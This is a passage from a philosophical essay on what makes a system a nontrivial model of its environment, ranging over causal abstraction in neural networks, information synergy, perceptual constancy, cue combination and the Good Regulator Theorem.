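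The rock does badly on this test. A random sequence of 1,000 As and Bs takes about 1,000 bits to describe, and so does a labelling of 1,000 successive states of the rock that produces the sequence. If the sequence simply alternates, the labelling is short ("odd minutes are A"), but so is the description of the sequence. In both cases, the labels alone give the sequence. By contrast, if a memory chip stores the random sequence, the mapping might be that a high voltage means A and a low one means B, reading the cells in order. That description is the same length for a million letters as for ten.

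The proposal resembles SilasBarta's idea of a shorter message about the environment, except that the message now has to include instructions for reading the controller. One problem is that the length of a description depends on the language. Putnam's mapping is short in a language with a single word for "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇". For any two general-purpose programming languages, the shortest descriptions differ by at most a fixed number of bits. That hardly matters for a million letters, but for a system with ten states it could easily exceed any difference in length between the mappings being compared. There is also no general procedure for finding the shortest description, so in practice one can only compare the best mappings found so far.

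Penalizing a mapping for its length does not restore Kennaway's requirement that a model's signals relate to one another as the target's properties do. The memory chip still passes, although its cells don't affect one another. A keycard with a long random code also passes, because knowing the card's code shortens the description of the lock by nearly the code's full length. The penalty helps detect structure that somebody has added through the mapping, but a separate condition is needed to specify what structure there should be.

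### Maps and detectors

Philosophers of mind have had a parallel dispute about whether structure separates models from mere detectors, which are mechanisms that respond to some condition and trigger a useful reaction, like the fibres in the frog's eye. In *Structural representations*, Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017) accept that structural similarity is easy to find and that most instances of it are irrelevant. They require that a system exploit the similarity, meaning that its success depends causally on how similar its internal structure is to the target's.

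Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's main example is the map in a rat's hippocampus. Certain cells there, called place cells, fire when the rat is in particular locations, and cells for nearby locations tend to be active together. The pattern of joint activity thus resembles the pattern of distances in the maze. If an experimenter could make the two patterns less alike, the rat should get worse at finding food. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski argue that the loss of similarity explains this failure, not just the change in the cells, since the same change would help the rat in one maze and hinder it in another. Nobody can therefore predict the rat's success from the cells alone. One can predict it from the similarity, at least up to a point, because a map with too much detail takes more effort to use and may reproduce accidents that will not recur.

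Alex Morgan argues against distinguishing detectors from systems that exploit structural similarity, because detectors have structural similarity too. The curvatures of a thermostat's strip have an order that matches the order of the room's temperatures. If the thermostat depends on this match, it exploits a structural similarity and the distinction disappears.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski answer that the thermostat doesn't need the order. If the strip's shape at 33 degrees were more like its shape at 17 than its shape at 34, the thermostat would still work, as long as that shape occurred only at 33 degrees and set the furnace correctly. This is true of some possible thermostats, but not of an ordinary one, in which the contact closes at every curvature on the cold side of a threshold. With the altered strip, the heating would come on at 33 degrees. Preventing this would require replacing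 the contact with a mechanism that used a lookup table to respond to each shape separately. But a mechanism with a lookup table could also use a scrambled map. For both the strip and the map, whether the order matters depends on the mechanism that reads it.

The difference between a thermostat and a map looks like one of degree. An ordinary thermostat has to put temperatures on the correct side of one threshold. A map of ten places has to get 45 distances roughly right, and a table for unscrambling a scrambled version would have to contain so much information that it would amount to another map. Other philosophers go further and treat structural models and detectors alike, because both depend on a correspondence with a target, and for both it is hard to say which target that is and how the correspondence can explain behaviour.

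Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's second distinction, between activity driven by the surroundings and activity driven from inside the system, holds up better. Someone who knows a city can walk across it by reacting to landmarks, turning left at the church and right at the second crossing. A stranger with satellite navigation follows instructions that depend on what happens inside the navigation system, which can also plan a trip for next week or compare routes that nobody will take. Place cells, too, can fire in sequences that correspond to possible routes while the rat is asleep or planning. The Smith predictor's simulation similarly produces an output before the real process does, whereas the thermostat's strip only follows the temperature. But this is a difference in how a system uses its states. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski say that internally driven activity is not sufficient without the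 similarity, and even a clock's activity is internally driven.

### Causal abstraction

Researchers can easily test whether the counterfactual transitions hold in a neural network, because they can set any activation to any value and run the remaining layers from there. It is hard to do the same with a rat's brain, which would have to be put into states it would never reach by itself. Atticus Geiger and colleagues have used such interventions to define what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm, building on Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern's work on when one causal model is a coarser version of another. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if there is a mapping from the network's states to the algorithm's states under which interventions on the network have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the algorithm.

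This is close to Chalmers's counterfactual condition. Some versions also include a condition about separate parts. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) restates one definition in which each variable of the algorithm corresponds to a set of variables in the network, no two sets overlap, and a fixed function maps the values in the set to that variable's value.

Geiger and colleagues test for causal abstraction with interchange interventions. One of their tasks is to determine whether the first two of four items match each other if and only if the last two do. An obvious algorithm computes "left pair equal" and "right pair equal" and then compares the two results. For the items A, A, B, C, only the left pair is equal, so the answer is no. For D, E, F, F, only the right pair is equal, so the answer is again no. The intervention reruns the network on the first input but replaces the activations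 that supposedly hold "left pair equal" with those from the second run. In the algorithm, the same swap makes both pairs count as unequal, so the answer becomes yes. If the network also answers yes, after answering no to both original inputs, that is evidence that those activations do what the algorithm's variable does. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

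It remains to find the right activations. A variable seldom has a neuron to itself, so researchers first re-describe the activations of a layer with an invertible function φ, which they call an alignment map. If h is the layer's activation for the first input and h* its activation for the second, the swap produces

h′ = φ⁻¹( φ(h), with one block of coordinates taken from φ(h*) )

and the network continues from h′. In the method of Geiger and colleagues, distributed alignment search, a computer adjusts φ until the network's answers after the swaps agree with the algorithm's as often as possible. They considered only rotations of the space of activations, which are linear. This reflects the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode variables along directions or flat subspaces in that space. The definition of causal abstraction, however, does not require φ to be linear.

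### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if φ can be any invertible function. They proved that, under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that performs the task. (They restrict the interventions to values that the network or the algorithm could reach on some input or through other such swaps, as researchers do in practice.)

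Sutter and colleagues assume that the possible inputs are countable, which is true of texts and digital images, and that the network solves the task. The network must also have enough neurons, in a suitable order, for each variable of the algorithm to have its own, with at least one left over in each layer. Different inputs must produce different activations in every layer, so that no information is lost. Every layer must also have, for each possible output, some activation that leads to it. The last two assumptions are the most open to doubt. They prove that transformers, the usual architecture for language models, almost surely lose no information while their weights are still random, ignoring rounding. They concede that some language models may be unable to produce every word in their vocabulary, but cite evidence that this is rare.

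The proof constructs φ layer by layer. Since the inputs are countable, the activations that can arise are countable too, whereas the real numbers are uncountable. We can therefore choose φ so that each single coordinate of φ(h) has a different value for every activation h that can arise. Any one coordinate then identifies the whole activation, so we can read from it the value of any of the algorithm's variables so far. A swap usually gives a combination of coordinates that no ordinary input produces, so we are free to choose where φ⁻¹ sends it. We choose an activation from which the network gives the answer that the algorithm would give after the swap.

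Putnam labelled the rock's states by looking up which letter came next in the automaton's sequence, and this φ similarly contains the algorithm's answers. The construction meets the counterfactual condition because it handles every permitted swap. Each coordinate may depend on every neuron in the layer, so although the algorithm's variables have separate coordinates, they may not occupy distinct physical regions, which Chalmers required in order to exclude components of this kind. The proof also resembles his wasteful system, in which each region stored a copy of everything. Those copies would soon have become larger than the universe, whereas the proof's copies take no extra room because a real number has infinitely many digits.

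Actual computers round their numbers, so the result might not matter in practice. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained alignment maps on real networks. For the task with two pairs, they used a small three-layer network that answered more than 99 per cent of ordinary inputs correctly. With linear maps, accuracy on the swaps dropped substantially in the third layer, as Geiger and colleagues had found, which might suggest that the network no longer kept the two comparisons separate there. With non-linear maps, however, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex map exceeded 80 per cent accuracy even on a network whose weights were still random.

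The one exception was an algorithm that copies the first item and then computes the answer in a single step. Its accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map, roughly what guessing achieves on a yes-or-no question. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their maps were too small, since the first item did seem identifiable from the activations. A mapping can exist even when a training procedure cannot find it.

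Another experiment used language models from the Pythia suite, with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The task was to complete a sentence in which one person gives something to another, where the next word should be the recipient's name. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. The two smallest networks never learned the task. Non-linear maps nevertheless aligned the algorithm with networks of every size, and the alignment was perfect when the weights were random. Training reduced the alignment somewhat in the two smallest networks. The largest network began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an alignment map with eight layers reached nearly perfect accuracy at every stage, including before training.

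These random networks cannot perform the task, so they do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Presumably, the map had learned to solve the task and to pick activations that made the network output the right name. High accuracy under interventions therefore does not show that a network computes the algorithm's variables, unless there is reason to think the map could not have solved the task itself.

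### Restricting the mapping

The obvious restriction is to allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia network, a linear map's accuracy rose roughly as the network learned the task, and came close to perfect only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, but that they cannot turn the intuition into an argument. Linear maps sometimes scored higher on the task than the network itself, so they too may compute part of the answer. And if a network encodes a variable non-linearly, a researcher who allows only linear maps will miss it. The dilemma for Sutter and colleagues is that allowing only linear maps assumes an answer to how networks encode variables, while unrestricted maps fit everything.

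This problem is more serious if non-linear encoding is common. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks that store repeated sequences in a clearly non-linear way, but adds that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained large language model. It treats the choice of mapping as part of the broader question of which operations on a system can count as evidence that it carries out a computation. Neuroscientists have had the same argument about mappings from brain recordings. Some think even arbitrary linear mappings are too permissive, while others think they are needlessly restrictive.

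One can also restrict linear maps further. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines a network's representations with linear maps that never lengthen a vector, in either direction. Such a map cannot amplify a faint trace of a variable into a strong signal. This resembles a charge for the mapping, although what it limits is the map's strength and not the length of its description. Researchers who train probes have tried to limit or measure the complexity of their probes for similar reasons, and according to Sutter and colleagues they never settled on a solution. (A theorem about controllers has the same weakness in an extreme form: the Good Regulator Theorem, as Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, observes, accepts any function as the mapping, even one that sends every state to the same value.)

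Two papers from 2026 suggest that a simple map with high accuracy is still not enough. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree under all corresponding interventions even if it remains unsettled where in the network each variable is. The agreement still holds if the network is re-described with any invertible function, though the variables may be thoroughly mixed in the new description. Locating them requires the further condition that each variable has its own block.

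*Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some linear maps find variables that the network does not use in the way researchers suppose. Such a map combines features that have no causal connection in the network, and the combination behaves like the variable in the researcher's hypothesis. In one test, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations were too limited to recover the meaningful variables in harder tasks, but more flexible linear maps made spurious findings more likely. The paper still recommends flexible maps where simple ones fail, provided that researchers check whether the causal pathway they find is genuine.

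Researchers can also restrict the map by fixing it on one set of inputs and testing it on others, which is the closest they can come to choosing the labels before seeing the system. Holding out examples at random is not enough, because the non-linear maps did well on unseen examples of the same sort, even in random networks. But when Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with entirely different names, its accuracy was low. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that a perfect map exists for the combined set of names but not that anyone could find it from half of them. Failure on new names counts against that particular map, but the network might still compute the variable in a way that another map would reveal.

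## Inference: combining inputs to reach a hidden variable

With a flexible enough mapping, one can find almost any variable in almost any system, so it may help to look at how a system produces its signal as well as what the signal matches. The thermostat's strip bends because the air next to it is warm. A navigator has to combine readings from a compass, a speed log and a clock to work out a ship's position, because none of these instruments shows it. Under the inference criterion, a signal models a hidden variable nontrivially when the system must combine inputs to compute that variable because no single input reveals it. The inputs may arrive together or over time.

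The clearest case needs only three bits. Let H be a hidden bit set by a fair coin toss, and K a bit set by a second, independent toss. The system receives K and X = H xor K, where the xor of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. X works like the landing light, with H and K as its two switches. K and X each carry 0 bits of information about H on their own, but together they carry 1, because K xor X always equals H. Cryptographers hide messages the same way, with K as the key.

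A device whose signal equals K xor X also does well on specificity. If K changes while H stays the same, both inputs flip and the signal does not change. If H changes while K stays the same, the signal flips. A device that passed on only one of its inputs could not do both.

### What the inputs give only together

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed a way to measure how much of the information about a target depends on combining inputs. For two inputs, they divide the information into four parts. Redundancy (R) is what both inputs provide, unique information (U₁ and U₂) is what only one of them provides, and synergy (S) is what neither provides without the other:

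I(H; X₁, X₂) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

I(H; X₁) = R + U₁

I(H; X₂) = R + U₂

In the xor case the left-hand sides are 1, 0 and 0. None of the parts can be negative, so R, U₁ and U₂ are all 0 and the synergy is 1 bit.

The three equations usually do not determine the four unknowns. Suppose the target consists of two independent fair bits, A and B. In one system, the first input is A and the second is B. In another, the first input contains A and K, and the second contains A and B xor K, where K is another independent fair bit, so recovering B requires both inputs. In both systems, each input alone carries 1 bit about the target and the two together carry 2. Intuitively, though, the first system has 2 bits of unique information and no synergy, while the second has 1 bit of redundancy and 1 of synergy. An older measure, interaction information, equals synergy minus redundancy (S − R) and is zero for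 both.

A definition of redundancy has to supply the missing equation. Williams and Beer take each possible outcome of the target, work out how much each input reduces the surprise of that outcome on average, keep the smaller figure, and then average over the outcomes. In both systems above, each input always cuts four possibilities to two, so this measure gives each system 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. This is sensible for the second system but odd for the first, whose inputs provide equal amounts of information about different things.

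*A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argued that the measure does not fully capture redundancy, and proposed a geometric one instead. *Shared Information* (2012) found it hard to give every part a plausible value even in a simple example based on XOR. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) reported that it is surprisingly difficult to keep all the parts nonnegative with three inputs. The dispute continues, and in *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) the sizes of the parts still depend on which measure of redundancy is used.

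Synergy is therefore clear in the pure case but a poor foundation for a general definition. One can avoid the dispute with a cruder test, which is whether the signal carries more information about the hidden variable than any single input does. But a device that merely stored A next to B would pass this test if the hidden variable were the pair.

### Size and distance

A 4-metre tree 40 metres away and a 1-metre shrub 10 metres away both span about 5.7 degrees of the visual field, because each one's height is a tenth of its distance. A signal that follows this angle is the same for both. To track size, a signal must combine the angle with the distance. For small angles in radians, height is roughly angle times distance, which gives 0.1 × 40 = 4 metres for the tree and 0.1 × 10 = 1 metre for the shrub.

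This is halfway to the xor case. Suppose the object is the tree or the shrub, at 10 or 40 metres, and all four combinations are equally likely. The largest angle can only come from the tree at 10 metres and the smallest from the shrub at 40, but half the time the angle is 5.7 degrees, which fits either object. The angle alone therefore carries half a bit about which object it is, the distance alone carries none, and together they carry 1 bit. The redundancy is therefore zero, and the equations give half a bit of unique information and half a bit of synergy.

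An eye does not receive distance as an input either, so the visual system has to estimate it from other cues, such as the difference between the two eyes' images, which can also be ambiguous. As a result, a person walking away doesn't seem to shrink, although their image on the retina does. Psychologists call this size constancy. Colour presents the same difficulty. Balthazar explains in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics* that the light reaching the eye is a product of the illumination, the share of light that the surface reflects, and the effect of whatever lies in between. If the air is clear, a white sheet that reflects 80 per cent of 100 units of light gives the same reading on a light meter as a grey card that reflects 20 per cent of 400.

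The frog's snapping also shows size constancy. Physiologists at first thought that the fibres Lettvin and colleagues had found were almost solely responsible for the snapping. Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, quote a summary of later findings that frogs usually ignore a small spot on the retina if a large, distant object casts it, but snap at a large spot if a small, near object casts it. The frog is responding to the object's real size, which cannot be determined from the spot alone.

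### Perceiving and sensing

The philosopher Tyler Burge thinks that constancies separate perception from mere sensing. *Origins of Objectivity*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of his 2010 book of that name, describes his argument as starting from underdetermination, the fact that many arrangements of objects could produce the same pattern on the retina. The visual system's processing favours some of these causes over others and usually arrives at the right one. In Burge's view, scientists cannot explain the resulting state by retinal stimulation alone. They also have to mention what it represents and whether it does so accurately. A thermostat's state can be called accurate or inaccurate too, but Burge considers this trivial, because we can fully explain what the thermostat does without mentioning accuracy. He holds that constancies are certainly sufficient for perception and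 conjectures that they are necessary.

This is close to the inference criterion, although Burge would dislike the word "inference" if it suggested reasoning. He says that a visual system doesn't represent the principles by which it works, just as the solar system doesn't represent Kepler's laws. This is compatible with the criterion, which requires the system to combine inputs, because a fixed circuit can do that without representing those principles.

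Adams and Maher doubt that constancy makes such a big difference. They point out that shivering has the function of indicating that an animal's core temperature has dropped, and an animal can shiver when it has not. So a response can be mistaken without any constancy, and they ask why it should matter that the cause of a visual state is further away. They also object that a cube's outline changes as one walks around it while a sphere's is a circle from every side, and it would be strange if people therefore perceived cubes but only sensed spheres.

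The sphere example is a good objection to requiring that the stimulation vary, but a weaker objection to requiring inference. A flat disc facing the eye also has a circular outline. To tell the two apart, the visual system has to combine the outline with other information, such as shading or the slightly different view from the other eye. It needs to combine inputs because they are ambiguous, whether or not they vary.

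Adams and Maher also object that real constancy mechanisms often produce a compromise between the object and its image. Suppose a visual system's signal for size were the angle times the distance to the power 0.8. If the tree moved from 10 metres to 40, its image would shrink by three quarters and the signal by about a quarter. *On Perceptual Constancy* goes further and argues that the goal of perception is only enough stability to guide action, not full constancy. Such a signal can still meet the criterion, since it follows size far better than the angle does. But it is less clear whether its target is size or something close to it.

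### Does combining inputs fix the target?

The distality problem was that a signal always carries at least as much information about the state of the sensor as about the object outside. Schulte (2018) argued in *Perceiving the World Outside* that constancies can solve it. In his example, which Balthazar quotes, certain cells in the toad's midbrain respond to an elongated object 1 centimetre high both when its image covers 2 degrees of the retina and when it covers 32. These correspond to distances of roughly 29 centimetres and less than 2 centimetres. The object is normally present whenever the cells fire, but no single pattern on the retina is, so Schulte concludes that the cells represent the object.

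The difficulty is that a disjunction of retinal patterns is also present every time: a small image with cues for a large distance, or a large image with cues for a small one, and so on. The xor device shows how serious this is, because its signal always equals H but also always indicates whether the two inputs differ, which is a simple fact about the inputs. The data processing inequality also still applies, however a system combines its inputs.

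Schulte therefore adds that a state represents the most natural of its normal causes, by which he means the least disjunctive. If two causes are equally natural, the state represents the more immediate one. For example, if some insects turned red whenever they ate potassium, and toads evolved to snap at the red ones because they needed potassium, the toad's state would represent something red and not something rich in potassium.

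In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, Garson finds the appeal to naturalness ad hoc and prefers Dretske's 1986 solution. Suppose a kangaroo rat can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and either is enough to trigger the same internal state. The state is then no more about the image than about the noise, and their common source is the snake. The rat can also learn new signs of a snake, such as a smell, so no fixed list of stimuli describes what the state responds to. In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* (2022), Schulte replies that Garson's criticisms are mistaken.

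Balthazar raises the different case of animals that have a mechanism for colour constancy but whose ancestors lived in light that never changed. The mechanism could have corrected for changes in the light but never had to. One particular pattern of stimulation was therefore present, along with the colour, every time the mechanism helped the ancestors, so Schulte's account gives no basis for saying that the mechanism represents one rather than the other. Balthazar regards this as a minor objection, but it suggests that the ability to combine inputs matters less than a history of detecting the same object from different inputs.

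Penalizing longer descriptions may make naturalness less arbitrary. If the visual system had only one cue to distance, "angle times distance cue" would be about as short a description of the signal as "size". With five cues that can stand in for one another, some of them learned, the description in terms of the retina becomes long, while "size" stays short. The penalty then favors the distal target because so many different inputs lead to it. The result still depends on the choice of language, and the penalty does not help with the xor device, which has only one route to H.

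### Votes and weighted averages

Most real inputs, unlike those in the xor case, are of some use separately. For example, three independent sensors might each report correctly, 80 per cent of the time, whether a window is open. The majority is right if all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), so it is right 89.6 per cent of the time. If the window is open half the time, one sensor's report carries about 0.28 bits of information about the window's state, and the majority verdict carries about 0.52.

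The number of votes on each side carries more information than the verdict alone, about 0.59 bits, because a unanimous verdict is right about 98.5 per cent of the time and a two-to-one verdict only 80 per cent. A system that keeps this distinction has a posterior rather than only a guess. These figures assume that the sensors err independently. If they shared a faulty power supply and always erred together, the majority would be right 80 per cent of the time, the same as any one sensor.

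Counting votes equally is also wrong if the sensors differ in quality. The Kalman filter, a standard method in engineering for estimating a quantity from noisy readings over time, weights each source by its reliability. Suppose that, from earlier readings, a room's estimated temperature is 20 degrees with a variance of 4, and a thermometer with a noise variance of 1 now reads 22.5. If both uncertainties follow bell curves, the update is

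weight on the reading = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

new estimate = 20 + 0.8 × (22.5 − 20) = 22.0

new variance = (4 × 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.8

The new estimate is closer to the reading because the reading was more reliable, and it is more certain than either source alone.

Before the next reading, the filter increases the variance to allow for changes in the room. If this adds 3.2, the variance returns to 4 and the weight is 0.8 again. The whole procedure then reduces to moving the estimate four fifths of the way to each new reading, and a device can do this without containing any variable for the uncertainty. The same weight would also be optimal if the room changed ten times as much and the thermometer were ten times as noisy. Like the cruise control's constant c, the number 0.8 depends on assumptions that nobody can recover from it. (There are theorems about when optimal behaviour requires a posterior,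 and researchers have looked for posteriors in trained networks.)

### Sight and touch

People seem to weight their senses in much the same way. Ernst and Banks (2002) had four people judge the height of a simulated raised bar, on average 55 millimetres tall, by sight, by gripping it between finger and thumb, or by both. A mirror hid the hand and reflected a three-dimensional image of dots, while two motorized devices pushed back against the fingers as a real bar would. Ernst and Banks could therefore make the seen height differ from the felt height, and make the image less reliable by scattering the dots in depth, at four levels of noise.

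They first measured each sense alone, by finding how much taller a second bar had to be before people picked it as the taller one 84 per cent of the time. For touch, this threshold was about 8.5 per cent of the bar's height. For sight, it rose from 4 per cent without noise to 20 per cent with the most noise. Reliability weighting then makes a definite prediction. The weight on sight should be

w = T_touch² / (T_sight² + T_touch²)

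where T is the threshold, and this comes to about 0.82 without noise and 0.15 with the most. So if a bar looked 58 millimetres tall and felt 52, it should seem about 56.9 millimetres tall in the first case and 52.9 in the second.

In the combined experiment, people compared a bar whose seen and felt heights differed by up to 6 millimetres with one whose heights agreed. The weights Ernst and Banks inferred from these comparisons were similar to the predicted ones. The thresholds also fell to about the predicted level, below those for sight or touch alone. The noise changed at random from trial to trial and each bar was presented for only a second, so people must have set the weights within that second. They received no feedback, and none noticed that the heights ever differed.

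Four people is a small sample, though the predictions came from separate measurements and left little room for adjustment. Ernst and Banks warn that people might ignore one sense if the conflict were larger. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005; this Burge is a vision scientist, not the philosopher) note that the experiments with nearly optimal results used visual and touch signals that came from the same place. Averaging the heights of two different objects would make little sense.

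The brain could produce this result without calculating variances. Ernst and Banks suggest that one group of neurons could respond to the seen height and another to the felt height, with each neuron responding most strongly to a particular value. If a later stage multiplied the two patterns of activity, the sharper pattern would have more influence on the combined estimate. Noise in the image would spread out the visual pattern and so reduce its influence automatically.

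### Is averaging inference?

A thermometer with a heavy bulb warms and cools slowly, so its reading is a weighted average of the temperatures of the past few minutes. A Kalman filter whose weight never changes does the same arithmetic. If the filter infers the temperature, it is hard to deny that the bulb does too, or that a brick does, since a brick also warms and cools slowly.

Synergy does not help to exclude the brick. In the earlier thermometer example, with a room variance of 4 and a noise variance of 1, one reading carries 1.16 bits about the room's temperature, and the average of two independent readings carries 1.58. Under Williams and Beer's measure, all the information in either reading is redundant, because the two are equally informative about every temperature. The extra 0.42 bits from averaging therefore count as synergy, just as the gain from an xor does.

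However, both readings were already estimates of the temperature, and averaging them only removes noise. Ernst (2006) lists the benefits of such redundant information as robustness, since one estimate can replace another that is missing or degraded, and greater reliability. An angle, by contrast, is not a noisy estimate of size. Measuring it a thousand times would give the angle very precisely but still not distinguish the tree from the shrub. This suggests a stricter criterion, that the inputs must be ambiguous about the hidden variable even without noise. Size constancy and the xor device would meet it, but the brick would not.

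The stricter form also excludes Ernst and Banks's experiment, because sight and touch both estimate height. That seems too harsh, since the people in the experiment also responded to a second hidden variable, the reliability of the image, by changing the weights they gave to sight and touch. A brick cannot do this, and gives a misleading draught the same weight as a real change in the room. It seems better to treat plain averaging as the weakest form of inference, and to ask what else the system takes into account in any more impressive case.

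### Lookup tables

The xor of two bits has a table with four rows: 00 gives 0, 01 gives 1, 10 gives 1, and 11 gives 0. A device that stores this table and looks up the answer produces the signal the criterion requires. It combines its inputs, since neither bit alone identifies the row. An xor device has little to do beyond mapping each pair of bits to its output, even if a lookup table seems too easy.

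With more inputs, the table looks less like inference. A majority vote among 101 sensors requires either a counter that goes up to 101 or a table with about 2.5 × 10³⁰ rows. The philosopher Ned Block used a similarly giant table in a thought experiment against the view that intelligent behaviour is enough for intelligence. His machine, now known as Blockhead, holds a conversation by looking up stored replies.

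One reason for saying that the table does not infer is that it lacks a separate part for each sensor, which the counter has. If one of the 101 sensors is now wired backwards, the counter needs one correction, to count that sensor's votes the other way. The table needs corrections in about 2 × 10²⁹ rows, those in which the other hundred sensors are evenly split. A weaker reason is that somebody else had to work out the table's answers. Kennaway's reply to the same argument about the thermostat's designer applies here too, since a table that had filled up by accident would work just as well.

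So the table meets the inference criterion as it stands, but fails a separate test, which requires its parts to correspond to parts of the problem. Adding that requirement to the definition of inference would mean the criterion was no longer about combining inputs. It seems clearer to say that a complete table can infer a hidden variable while having very little structure. In practice, complete tables are rare because few systems have received every combination of inputs, and an incomplete table gives no output for a combination it doesn't list.

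### One variable behind several experiments

*How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables* (Ried, Eva and colleagues, 2019) compares a learner that fills in a table with one that has room for hidden variables. The simulated world contains 27 objects, one for each combination of three masses, three charges and three sizes. The learner can try six experiments, each with three possible outcomes. Two of the experiments depend on mass (weighing the object and hitting it), two on charge and two on size. In each round, the learner sees only an object's number, from 1 to 27. It predicts the outcome of one experiment and gets a reward if the prediction is correct.

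The simpler learner links every object directly to every prediction, and a reward strengthens the link it has just used. It is in effect a table of 27 × 6 = 162 answers. The other learner has nine extra nodes between the objects and the predictions, with no preassigned roles. It moves at random from the object to one of these nodes and then to a prediction, with stronger links more likely to be chosen, and a reward strengthens both links it used.

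The table learned much faster, getting about 90 per cent of its predictions right within 10,000 rounds, while Ried and colleagues gave the other learner 5 million. But the other learner's nodes came to work as labels. In one learner, for instance, three of the nine nodes divided the objects into three groups, and each of these nodes led to a definite outcome in the same two experiments. By grouping experiments in this way across 20 learners, Ried and colleagues found 3.00 ± 0.32 hidden variables, each affecting 2.05 ± 0.30 experiments, compared with true numbers of 3 and 2.

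They then withheld all feedback on one combination of object and experiment, and tested the learners on it. The table was right one third of the time, which is chance. The learners with extra nodes were right 69 ± 25 per cent of the time. When hitting an object has shown that it is heavy, the object is strongly linked to the node for heavy objects, which experience with other objects has already linked to a high reading on the scale. The spread is wide, and the researchers had helped by providing exactly as many extra nodes as there were values to label (three variables with three values each). Preliminary tests suggested that having too many nodes slows learning only a little, but that having too few seriously hinders it.

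Ried and colleagues require each hidden variable to affect several experiments. If mass affected only the reading on the scale, a node for "heavy" would just duplicate the prediction "high reading", and there would be no reason to think that the learner had found a hidden cause of the readings. The learner also could not predict the result for an untested combination, since no other experiment would give evidence about the object's mass.

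This helps with the xor device as well. With one pair of inputs, nothing distinguishes "H is 1" from "the inputs differ". We can add a second pair, L and H xor L, where L is another independent random bit. The bits in the second pair differ whenever those in the first pair do, although no single bit from the first pair tells us anything about any single bit from the second. A device that uses the first pair to predict whether the second will differ relies on something the two pairs share. One could still describe its signal as a fact about the first pair, but this would not explain why the prediction succeeds.

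Unlike the systems in the earlier cases, Ried and colleagues' trained learner receives a single number that determines the object's mass, so it does not have to combine several inputs, as an eye must to find an object's size. The combining took place during training, when the results of different experiments changed the same links. The learner's nodes count as inferred only if the criterion includes inputs from the whole of training. In that case, a trained learner might contain the results of an inference that it no longer performs.

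### The perfect sensor

The criterion also seems to penalize accurate sensors. Suppose a device estimates whether a window is open from the room's temperature record, and its heating control uses the estimate. An engineer replaces the estimation process with a switch on the window frame that is never wrong, and connects the switch to the same internal signal. The signal now tracks the window more accurately, and the heating control uses it in the same way. But the switch alone shows whether the window is open, so the device no longer infers anything, and by the criterion its model of the window has become trivial.

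One could reply that "trivial" describes how the device gets the signal, not how good the signal is, and that the switch now does the work the device used to do. This is reasonable, but it makes the answer depend on where we draw the device's boundary. For example, a satellite navigation receiver seems like a perfect sensor from the rest of the ship, because it supplies the position directly. But the receiver works out that position by combining the timing of signals from at least four satellites, none of which gives the position alone. The ship therefore infers its position only if we count the receiver as part of the ship, and that choice makes no difference to how the ship steers.

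Dretske accepted something like the harsher verdict. He conceded that an organism with only one way of detecting a thing, such as a bacterium that finds north with an internal magnet, has no clear capacity to misrepresent it, because we can always say that its internal state correctly indicates the pull on the magnet. The window switch can be described the same way, as correctly indicating the position of its own contact. But people who install such a switch readily say that it can be wrong about the window if somebody tapes the contact down. It is therefore safer to treat inference as one way for a signal to be a nontrivial model than as the only way.

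## Theorems that say a good controller has a model

Replacing an inference with a window switch only improves the heating, so good results seem to be a poor guide to what a device contains. But several theorems appear to show that a controller that does its job well must have a model of what it controls. Kennaway would be wrong about thermostats if these theorems applied to them. However, each theorem defines "model" differently, and some very simple objects meet those definitions.

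### A regulator that depends on the system

Roger Conant and the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby wanted to prove that the brain works by building a model of its environment, which others had only suggested. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), they call the regulator's action R, the state of the rest of the system S, and the outcome Z, which R and S together determine. In one example, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. S covers the bird's flight and the gun's movement, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z is whether the shot hits.

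A regulator is successful, in their sense, if it makes the entropy of Z as low as possible, so that the outcome varies little. It is a model of S if R is a function of S, which means that each state of S goes with exactly one action. They chose this definition after considering many others, with examples ranging from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral to a subway map on which only the connections are right, and finding no natural boundary between models and other things. They remarked that it might seem possible to make almost any claim true, including the one in their title, by adjusting the definitions.

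A small case illustrates the proof's two steps. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) considers a system with three equally likely states. In two of them, the regulator always produces outcome A. In the third, it tosses a coin between an action that leads to A and one that leads to C. The probability of A is then 5/6 and that of C is 1/6, so the outcome has an entropy of 0.65 bits. If the regulator always chose the action that leads to A, the entropy would be zero. In general, a regulator that mixes two outcomes in the same state of S can lower the entropy by shifting probability towards the outcome that is more common overall. An optimal regulator must therefore produce a single outcome in each state of S.

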